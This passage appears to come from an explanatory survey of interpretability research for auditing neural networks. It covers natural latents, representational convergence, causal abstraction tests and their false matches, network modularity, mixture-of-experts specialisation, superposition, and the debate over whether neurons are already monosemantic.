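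At the time, the theorems mostly concerned infinitely large systems and left open how a mind or network encodes an abstraction. Wentworth agreed with both criticisms and said he was working on them. He later added that finite systems were harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorem largely resolves the first criticism because it covers finite systems and has explicit error bounds.

The reviewers also objected that the definitions depend on how the world is divided into variables. Wentworth replied that physical causes act locally, which gives a strongly preferred division, and that nobody would choose variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space. The reviewers weren't convinced, since physicists describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes the positions of all the particles. The objection seems stronger for neural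 networks. Layers come in a fixed order, but the neurons within a layer usually have no natural neighbours, so the auditor has to choose what counts as X₁ and X₂.

The reviewers also worried that Wentworth had run few experiments on what he considers a mainly empirical claim. He answered that he had run some small ones on networks that read handwritten digits, and that he was trying to reach the right theory quickly before building a defensible case for it. He and the reviewers agreed that the circuits researchers have managed to interpret are mostly small and simple, such as edge detectors, and that interpretation gets much harder in a network's later layers.

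At the end of 2025 Wentworth still considered natural latents a major foothold, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. But he and Lorell had moved most of their effort to finding the next one, and they didn't know what it would look like. They described the question of how structure in the world comes to be represented inside a network as wide open. Natural latents specify what information has to pass between two parts but reveal much less about its format, which an auditor needs to know to find the information.

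A more philosophical objection, raised in 2026, is that natural summaries depend on the observer and the scale of observation. Even in the gas example, physicists calculate entropy by dividing the gas's possible states into cells, and they have to choose the size of the cells because the motion of the molecules doesn't determine it. Physics as a whole looks like a patchwork of theories that each work at their own scale. AI systems also learn from photographs, scans and texts that people made with human instruments for human purposes, so systems that agree may be converging on the human-scale world rather than on anything more universal.

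The point about entropy is weaker than it looks, because resizing the cells only adds a constant to the entropy. Temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy, so it stays the same. The point about human data is stronger, but auditors don't need concepts that aliens would share. Convergence on concepts for the human-scale world would be enough for most of their work. It would help less with systems that work at scales or on problems for which people have no concepts yet.

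### Do different models converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, as evidence that learners converge. It holds that as models become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations.

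To test whether models converge on similar representations, researchers give two models the same inputs and compare the activations. One type of measure finds each input's nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many match. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities among the inputs in each model and gives a score from 0 to 1. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says researchers disagree about what the models are converging to.

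Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked how much of the similarity between models would arise by chance. Bigger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best match. Two 24-layer models give 576 pairs to choose from, while two 80-layer models give 6,400. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), once Gröger and colleagues corrected for such effects, the trend towards greater similarity in CKA largely disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbours remained. This means that larger models are increasingly similar in which inputs they represent as close together, but not in how close those inputs are.

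The correction may have partly caused this result. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score over many layers can remove a trend in CKA, so they consider it an open question whether models converge in their overall structure.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives auditors more reason to worry. It compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and finds that they converge mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer. The similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models (CKA score 0.864) were also more alike than trained ones (0.612), which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture. These scores don't bear directly on the better-supported finding about neighbours. Still, auditors mostly want to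 know how a model decides what to do, which seems to be where the models have least in common.

### Testing a proposed abstraction

To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as their account predicts. Similar activations alone don't show that the model uses this information. The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) reports that scientists have also applied it to weather patterns and human brains.

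Suppose someone claims that a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, by carrying a one. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't. The tester runs the model on both, then copies the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the second run into the first. If the claim is right, the model should now answer 81 instead of 91. In general, for every pair of inputs b and s, the model's output on b with those activations taken from s should equal the claimed algorithm's output on b with the corresponding variable's value taken from s. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the two outputs match.

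The carry probably won't have a neuron to itself. Researchers therefore put the activations through a reversible mapping, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and reverse the mapping. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the usual method, distributed alignment search, which trains a linear mapping to make the swaps work. Correct outputs alone don't show where the network stores each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) therefore uses a stricter definition, constructive abstraction, in which each variable has its own non-overlapping block of coordinates.

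The tests also take work, because someone has to supply the expected answer for each pair of prompts. A set of 1,000 prompts makes 999,000 ordered pairs, although a tester can use a sample. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) avoid much of this work by declaring how a swap should change the answer and reading the expected answers from the model itself. Their method did about as well as the supervised one on a standard benchmark with the same amount of data and training. The tester still has to think of the right high-level account.

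### Why the mapping has to be restricted

A more serious problem is that a sufficiently flexible mapping can make almost any account pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network, provided that five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
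- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has states that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

The assumption that each layer still contains the whole input is fairly mild, but it allows the mapping between the network and the algorithm to work like a giant lookup table. The mapping can send every swapped state to one that produces the answer the algorithm would give. All the knowledge of the algorithm is then in the mapping, so an auditor learns nothing about the network from a perfect score.

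In practice, the mappings worked even on networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Only the larger models learned the task. Using non-linear mappings, the researchers perfectly matched an algorithm for the task to models of every size while their weights were still random.

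They also trained a small network to compare two pairs of inputs and determine whether both pairs match or both differ. With linear mappings, the results for the intermediate comparisons got much worse in the third layer, which appears to show where in the network the computation happens. But non-linear mappings gave almost perfect results in every layer.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions, usually rotations in practice, restores most of the test's value, because a rotation cannot encode a lookup table. In the largest language model tested, the score with linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the score with the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start of training. But the restriction is justified only if networks store the relevant variables linearly, since an auditor who relies on linear mappings could miss a variable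 stored in some other way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though researchers have found non-linear storage in small networks trained to repeat sequences.

Testing on new material also helps, provided it differs from the training material in the right respect. Sutter and colleagues found that the non-linear mapping did well on new sentences with familiar names but scored poorly when the names in testing differed from those in training, as one would expect if it had memorised the names.

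Even linear mappings can produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start from a model in which one direction in the activations separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear mapping can combine the two directions into one coordinate. Swapping that coordinate makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb, although neither English nor the model has such a rule. They prove this can happen with any two directions that separate the groups cleanly enough, and even with rotations under stricter conditions.

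The same thing happened with the carry. Rotations had failed to find a representation of it in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed a slightly more flexible linear mapping, with two adjustable dimensions, the swaps changed the tens digit as predicted. But deleting those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it added almost as well without them. This is strong evidence of a false match but not proof, since models can sometimes compensate for a deleted component.

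Mapping the model's answer at each point in those two dimensions revealed another reason for caution. Sums with a carry and sums without one formed separate groups, but moving from one group to the other didn't change the answer. The answer changed only in a perpendicular direction, where none of the original sums lay. The model does follow the rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, and for that rule each group of sentences lay in the region that produced its verb form.

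## How modular trained networks are

Training doesn't label a network's parts, so an auditor has to find them. A network has structural modularity if its neurons form groups with strong connections within them and weak ones between them. It has functional modularity if each group does its own job, so that switching a group off ruins that job and leaves the others intact. Structural modularity would give an auditor narrow interfaces between groups, and a short contract could describe each group if the network were also functionally modular.

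A network can be modular in its connections without being modular in its functions, and the reverse is also possible. Two groups of neurons with almost no connections between them might each do half of every task. The same neurons can also do two jobs without interference if each job uses a different pattern of activity.

### Measuring the connections between groups

The usual measure of structural modularity is the normalised cut. It treats the network as a graph in which every neuron is a point and the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, is the strength of a connection. For a division into k groups,

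n-cut = W₁/vol₁ + W₂/vol₂ + … + W_k/vol_k,

where Wᵢ is the total strength of the connections that leave group i. The volume, volᵢ, adds up the connection strengths of all the neurons in the group, so a connection inside the group counts twice, once from each end.

In a small example, two adjacent layers have four neurons each, with all 16 possible connections between them. Group A contains two neurons from each layer, and group B contains the rest. Each group has 4 internal connections, and 8 connections cross between the groups. If the internal connections have strength 1 and the crossing ones 0.25, the crossing strength is 8 × 0.25 = 2 and each group's volume is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10. Each group contributes 2/10, so the normalised cut is 0.4. If all 16 connections had strength 1, each group would contribute 8/16 and the cut would be 1. Dividing the cut by the number of groups gives the average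 share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it, which is 20% in the first case and 50% in the second.

Even a random network can be divided better in some ways than in others, so researchers need a baseline to judge how modular a trained network is. For *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Filan and his colleagues trained small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, then pruned them by removing 90% of the weights. They used a fast approximate method to divide each network into four groups with a low cut. They also made 320 copies of each network, randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, and divided every copy in the same way. Each copy has the same weights in different places, so if the original has a lower cut than all 320 copies, the difference must come from how training arranged the weights.

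All ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, were more modular than all of their shuffles. So were seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits, but only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were less modular than all of their shuffles. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only about 42% of test images correctly, but this doesn't explain the result, because another ten trained with dropout (switching off neurons at random during training) were no more accurate, and nine of them were more modular than all of their shuffles.

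The trained Fashion-MNIST networks were only slightly more modular than their shuffled copies. Their average cut was 1.88 over four groups, so about 47% of a typical group's connection strength led outside it, compared with 50% for the shuffled copies. The paper describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic". Their groups are much less separate than the modules of switches that each exposed one bit out of five.

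The small effect seems to come from learning. Networks trained on random images they couldn't memorise were generally no more modular than their shuffled versions. When the researchers cut the training set to 3,000 random images, which the networks could memorise, all ten were more modular than every one of their shuffled versions.

A year later Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, repeated the work with twelve groups and larger networks. Medium-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10 were mostly no more modular than their shuffled versions unless training included both dropout and pruning. Well-known classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, were reliably more modular than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. It is mildly encouraging that modularity persisted in bigger networks doing harder tasks.

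They also tested whether modular tasks produce modular networks. Some networks saw two different digits side by side and had to add them, which lets separate groups of neurons read the two halves. Others saw two images of the same digit and had to name it. The adding networks were more modular than the naming networks relative to shuffled versions of each, but not in absolute terms. Later researchers found that the clusters in pretrained networks were highly interconnected, and some researchers now train networks to be modular instead.

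Another weakness of the normalised cut is that it uses only the weights, so if a neuron stays off for every input, its weights still count in full. To find out what a group of neurons does, researchers have to run the network.

### Testing whether groups have separate jobs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for functional modules by learning masks. They froze a trained network's weights, gave each weight an on/off switch, and trained the switches to preserve the network's performance on one chosen function while turning off as many weights as possible. The weights that stay on are the module for that function.

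In one experiment, a network had to add or multiply two-digit numbers, depending on an instruction. The two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in the middle layers, so the network had partly specialised.

In another experiment, networks learned to do two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. They learned addition twice, whereas a programmer would write one addition procedure and call it twice. Removing every weight needed for the first sum cut accuracy on it from 100% to 20% in an ordinary network, and to 2% in a recurrent network, which works in steps and could have done one sum after the other. Accuracy on the second sum was still 94% in the ordinary network and 100% in the recurrent one. Similarly, Csordás and colleagues found that networks that translate written commands into actions used special weights for some combinations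 of commands, even though those combinations followed the same rules as the rest.

An auditor therefore couldn't save work by checking only one adder, because the network has two different ones and an error in one may not appear in the other. But these were small networks on artificial tasks, and larger models may reuse parts more.

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) grouped neurons by similarity of function and scored each grouping with another common measure, Q. Q is the share of all similarity that lies within a group, minus the share expected by chance, summed over all groups. If the connection strengths in the eight-neuron example were similarities, each group would hold 40% of the total against an expected 25%, so Q would be 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. With all 16 connections equal, Q would be 0.

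Neurons can be similar because they respond to the same inputs or because they affect the output in the same way. Lange and colleagues measured both kinds of similarity in 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits, and found that they gave very different groups. This complicates writing contracts for groups of neurons, because neurons that respond to the same inputs may affect the output in different ways.

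They had also predicted that dropout would make networks less modular, but it raised the modularity score. It did so by turning neurons into near-copies of one another, without dividing up the work. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why dropout increased modularity in Filan's experiments. If so, some of that modularity makes auditing harder, because ablating one copy can have little effect while another does the same job, as with two French detectors.

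### Functions that share neurons

All of these studies assign whole neurons or weights to modules. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that this misses a lot of structure. Suppose one neuron's activation is A + B and another's is A − B, where A and B are signals for two different jobs. Switching off either neuron damages both jobs. But the sum of the two activations depends only on A and the difference only on B, so removing one of these removes one signal and leaves the other alone. Using the sum and difference in place of the original activations amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees.

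A rotation can't put two signals on separate axes if their directions aren't at right angles. This happens, for example, if the first neuron carries A + B and the second carries only B. Subtracting the second activation from the first still recovers A, but this linear map stretches the space as well as turning it.

Saha and colleagues therefore test for modularity at three levels. The strictest level requires each function to have its own neurons. The next requires each function to have its own subspace, meaning a set of directions, after a rotation. The loosest replaces the rotation with an invertible linear map that may stretch some directions more than others, up to a limit. Functions that separate at one level also separate at every looser level. At every level, the method learns a subspace for function A, another for function B, and a residual that holds everything else.

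The test for success comes from neurology, where a double dissociation means that damage to one area impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second area does the reverse. The researchers delete each subspace in turn and measure how much accuracy falls on both tasks. Their index is

smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop,

or zero if that is negative. For example, they trained recurrent networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. The networks got about 87% of trials right on both. Under a linear map, deleting the motion subspace lowered accuracy by 36 points on motion and 4 on colour. Deleting the colour subspace lowered it by 31 points on colour and 3 on motion. The index is therefore about 0.31 − 0.04 = 0.27. Guessing gives 50% on this task, so even a perfect separation would have scored only about 0.37.

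The main experiment used recurrent networks of 256 neurons, with each network trained on eleven tasks. The researchers tried to separate two tasks that have nothing in common, pointing away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Earlier work had found specialised neurons in networks that use the softplus activation function, but not in networks that use tanh, which flattens out at both ends. The first two columns of figures below give the index for each type of network.

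| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks | Swin-Base, style / content | GPT-2 XL, syntax / meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 | 7.2 / 2.6 | 0.85 / 0.48 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 | 16.1 / 5.3 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

In the tanh networks, even a search for the best grouping of neurons reached only 0.08, so nearly all the separation appears only when the axes can be rotated.

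The other two columns come from pretrained models and a different test. For Swin-Base, an image model, the style figure is how many times more often an image's nearest neighbours share its style in the style subspace than in the content subspace, and likewise for content. A ratio of 1 means no separation. Content and style are thoroughly mixed at the level of neurons, separate moderately after a rotation, and separate strongly after a linear map. Most of the other image models behaved similarly, but the ResNet family barely separated style at any level. For GPT-2 XL, a language model, the syntax score is 0 if the syntax subspace is no better than the meaning subspace at finding sentences with the same grammar, and 1 if the meaning subspace finds none of them. The meaning score works the same way with the subspaces swapped.

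The controls suggest that these maps don't create the separation measured with them, which was a concern because a flexible enough mapping can make almost any account of a network pass, as the previous section described. On the motion and colour task, the real maps scored 0.26, while maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01 and random maps with the same amount of stretching scored below 0.001. The index also stayed low, as it should, for pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as the same comparison with and without a delay. For these pairs it never exceeded about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings.

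For an auditor, this is the best evidence so far that a network can look thoroughly mixed and still be separable, but it would be hard to base an audit on the method. The researcher has to name both functions in advance and supply examples of each, while auditors often worry most about functions nobody has thought to name. The method also separates only two functions at a time, and it is not yet known whether one map can separate many at once.

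The language models had only 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers tested them by retrieval without deleting anything. Retrieval can't show whether a model uses the information in a subspace. In the paper's recurrent networks, for example, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion signal well, yet deleting it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

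Deleting the residual in the motion and colour networks lowered performance by about 15 points on both tasks, so it holds or supports something both tasks rely on. An auditor who checked only the two named subspaces would miss it.

### Large language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used ablation on six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To score a neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two prompts by how strongly the answer depends on that activation. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, about 1,300 to 2,500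 depending on the model.

Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their combined top neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The researchers then ran the model on one task while replacing the activations of another task's top neurons with those from the other prompt in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were from the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't. Language was the most separate domain. Disrupting its neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on everything else. Social reasoning was the least clear case, and its ablation results weren't statistically significant.

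Large language models have some functional modularity at the level of neurons, though no one designed it. This modularity seems to depend on the model's ability, since GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad split between language and everything else.

The separation is strongest among the few most important neurons and fades beyond them. With the top 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Some of this fading is inevitable as the sets grow, but the ablations show the same trend. In one 32-billion-parameter model, disrupting the top 5% of neurons for a task lowered scores on tasks in other domains by about 17 points, compared with 2 points for the top 0.1%. An auditor who wants to rule out effects between domains therefore needs to examine more than the top 0.1%.

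Two tasks in the same domain also share only 12.9% of their combined top neurons, or about 23% of each task's. Mapping one arithmetic task therefore leaves much of the next one unmapped. The domains come from neuroscience, while auditors look for things like malware. Malware is code, so a model would probably write it largely with the same neurons it uses for harmless programs.

Researchers can also derive the groups from the model instead of choosing tasks first. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the neurons of a 3-billion-parameter model into 10, 15 or 20 modules, and a language model labels each module from the texts that activate it most. With 10 modules, a single large one covers programming, and with 20 it splits into several, including one for analysing and debugging code. This resembles the hierarchy an auditor would want. But the researchers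 choose the number of modules, and the labels describe what a module responds to, which may differ from how it affects the output.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) finds that some behaviours depend on very few neurons. Nine neurons spread over seven layers handle the plural "-s", and another nine, spread over nine layers, handle the choice between "there is" and "there are". These groups are small enough for the researchers to test every subset, 512 for each group of nine. The tests used only prompts where the group had already proved necessary and sufficient, so they don't show how often other neurons do the same job.

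### Models with built-in divisions

Many large language models now have a kind of modularity by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains dozens of separate blocks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. Designers introduced experts mainly to save computation, and ordinary training doesn't require them to specialise by subject. If they did, with one handling law and another chemistry, an auditor would have ready-made modules with a visible interface.

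Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that the experts in mixture-of-experts models mostly don't specialise by subject. They gave three such models exam questions in nine subject areas and compared the experts that the router favoured in each. The sets for two areas overlapped by about 87% on average, or about seven experts in a model that uses eight at a time. They call this shared group a standing committee. It seems to handle grammar and the structure of reasoning, while experts used less often supply specialist knowledge.

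The figure may be too high because Wang and colleagues normally recorded the router's choice at the last token of each prompt, and multiple-choice questions on different subjects may well end in the same words. Do, Le and Tran (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, reporting domain-specific experts in ten models with 3.8 billion to 120 billion parameters. The answer also depends on what counts as specialising. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives each expert separate scores for the tokens it receives and the tokens its output makes more likely, both relative to the average for its layer.

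Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, largely explain the disagreement by looking inside the experts. In six ordinarily trained models, they picked the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most on a given kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code. These sets overlapped by 58–74% between two samples of the same kind of text and by 15–24% between different kinds, compared with about 6% expected by chance. So the neurons specialise, but those for one subject are spread across experts that also handle other subjects.

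Each subject's neurons are scattered unevenly across the experts. Between 13% and 23% of experts hold more than their share of a given subject's neurons, and together they contain 66–83% of the neurons that are important for that subject alone. The router also sends these experts more text on their subject, by 4 to 26 percentage points. An auditor could use this to decide where to look first, but couldn't skip the remaining experts. Only 28–40% of the neurons important for one kind of text are exclusive to it.

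Zhou and colleagues also tracked how the neurons' importance changed during training in three model families with public checkpoints. During the main training run, the ranking of neurons kept shifting from one saved version to the next, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, even where the ranking of whole experts looked stable. During post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, the correlations were above 0.99. A map of which neurons matter for which subject would therefore stay nearly accurate through post-training, which should help an auditor who wants to recheck only what has changed. However, the ranking measures only how much a neuron contributes, so a neuron could keep its rank while its effect on the output changes.

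## Whether a single neuron has a single meaning

An auditor who knows which neurons matter for a subject still has to find out what each one does. To check a network part by part, the auditor needs a description of each part that holds on every input, much as a procedure's contract holds for every caller. Neurons are the obvious parts to describe, because the network computes with them and an auditor can find them without training anything. For years, though, most interpretability researchers thought neurons were the wrong unit, largely because so many looked polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things.

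The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. It fires for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

If a neuron means "cat" in one picture and "car" in another, its description has to cover both, and the auditor has to work out which one applies. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that activate a polysemantic neuron as a mixture of K groups and looks for a separate explanation of each. If K averages three, describing all the neurons takes about three times as much work, but the work still grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Combinations of meanings can add much more work. If a later neuron takes input from ten earlier ones with two meanings each, its inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of meanings,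 compared with one if each earlier neuron had a single meaning. Many of these combinations may never occur, but the auditor has to establish which.

### Superposition in a toy network

Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. According to this hypothesis, a network has more features to represent than neurons, so it represents them as overlapping directions instead of using a separate neuron for each. This works because most features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, so any two rarely appear together. For example, few pictures contain both a cat and a car.

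In 2022 researchers tested the idea on networks small enough to examine completely. The input is a list x of n made-up features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and the column is the direction that the network gives that feature. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training tries to minimise the average over many inputs of the loss,

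L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers assign to feature i.

With five features and two dimensions, the trained network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four. At 90% it kept all five, with their directions spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon.

To calculate the interference between features in the pentagon, suppose every direction has length 1 and the features are equally important, each either 0 or 1. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours (72 degrees apart) and −0.81 for the rest (144 degrees). If only feature 1 is present, Wᵀh is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. ReLU sets the negative values to 0. Setting each constant in b to −0.31 also removes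 the false signals for features 2 and 5. Feature 1 comes out as 0.69 instead of 1, so the loss is 0.31², or about 0.10.

If features 1 and 2 are both present, the network recovers them exactly, because each one's overlap with the other offsets the constant. If features 1 and 3 are both present, they partly cancel each other, and both add to feature 2, which lies between them. The output is then 0 for features 1 and 3 and 0.31 for feature 2, so the only feature in the output is one that was absent from the input. The loss is about 2.10.

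Whether the pentagon is the better arrangement depends on how sparse the features are. If each feature is independently present 1% of the time, the pentagon's average loss is about 0.006. A network that gives two features a dimension each and drops the other three has an average loss of about 0.030, five times as much. If each feature is present half the time, the pentagon's loss is about 1.47. The other network's loss is lower, at 0.75, because it always outputs one half for the features it dropped.

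Each of the two dimensions corresponds to a neuron. If the first neuron lies along feature 1, the five features change its activation by 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The neuron responds to all five, however unrelated they are, and describing what it responds to would require listing them. So superposition would produce polysemantic neurons. The toy network doesn't show how many of the polysemantic neurons in real networks are caused by superposition.

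### Other causes

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways that a neuron could respond to unrelated things without superposition. The features' directions could be at right angles to one another but not line up with the neurons, as with the two neurons described earlier with activations A + B and A − B. A network could also store features non-linearly, for instance by using a neuron's weak activations for one property and its strong ones for another. Or it could use codes in which no single neuron stands for a feature. For example, three on/off neurons could number eight animals in binary, and each neuron would fire for four animals with nothing in common.

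A commenter on the post adds that the neuron may have a single meaning that people don't recognise. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might look at a direction that tracks entropy and see only a strange assortment of examples.

These causes take very different amounts of work to address. A rotation can separate the features in the A + B case, and an unfamiliar concept needs only a better description. If the cause is superposition, the auditor has to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features, and then check that the second network is faithful to the first.

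### The claim that networks are "already clean"

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. He had helped produce that evidence. He calls his view a working hypothesis and says most neurons can be understood directly.

He now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the pointed fronts of bullet trains also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. HeadTopics adds that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. "V shapes" is a more useful description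 than "cats and cars" because it also covers pictures that contain neither. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, as expected if it detects V shapes.

The original case for superposition also included a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could read it from them. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

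His retraining experiments are harder to dismiss than either reinterpretation. When he first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with later improvements in network design, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict neurons that respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

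Those results concern one family of image models, and the original InceptionV1 provides some evidence on the other side. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to its early layers and revealed curve detectors that nobody had found by looking at single neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. At least in those layers, the neurons don't seem to be a complete list of what the network represents.

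Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed responses to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new meanings during training as offshoots of those it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr" but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Decoding the addresses revealed more words with "pr".

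This helps an auditor less than it helps a researcher who wants to know why a neuron responds as it does. An auditor who has read that a neuron detects "iy" won't expect it to fire on "do it yourself", so the description has to list that branch too. Knowing how the branches grew may make them easier to find, but it doesn't shorten the list.

### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023 Cammarata and others at OpenAI tried to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. One language model read texts on which a neuron fired and wrote an explanation. A simulator then used only the explanation to guess how strongly the neuron would fire on each word, and the researchers compared the guesses with the real activations. The explanations captured more than half the variance for only about 1.7% of the neurons (roughly 5,200).

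According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled examples of those neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2023, so the whole increase must come from better tools and a different standard.

Activations in GPT-2 XL are nearly always positive or close to zero. In many newer models, each neuron multiplies two numbers together, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts each end as a "neuron pole". His preliminary estimates for one such model, Qwen3-32B, are that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

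In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures come from tests that measure different things. The 2023 test measured how well an explanation predicts activations, so "cat faces and car fronts" could have scored well if the neuron fired reliably on both. The new test checks whether a pole has one main meaning. A neuron with an obvious topic could pass even if nobody can predict how strongly it fires. Counting poles also raises the score, since a neuron with one meaning at each end counts as two clean poles even if the meanings are unrelated. That seems fair, because an auditor can tell the two apart by the sign of the activation, but it doubles the number of items to describe.

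Cammarata says the new figure also depends on how many of the weak activations the researcher includes and on what counts as one thing. In small samples that he studied more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures if he considered only strong activations. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but he kept one in the essay because early readers felt lost without it.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Part of this disagreement is about words, and an auditor can largely avoid it by asking how well a description of the neuron predicts what it does, however many meanings it has.

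### How well descriptions predict neurons

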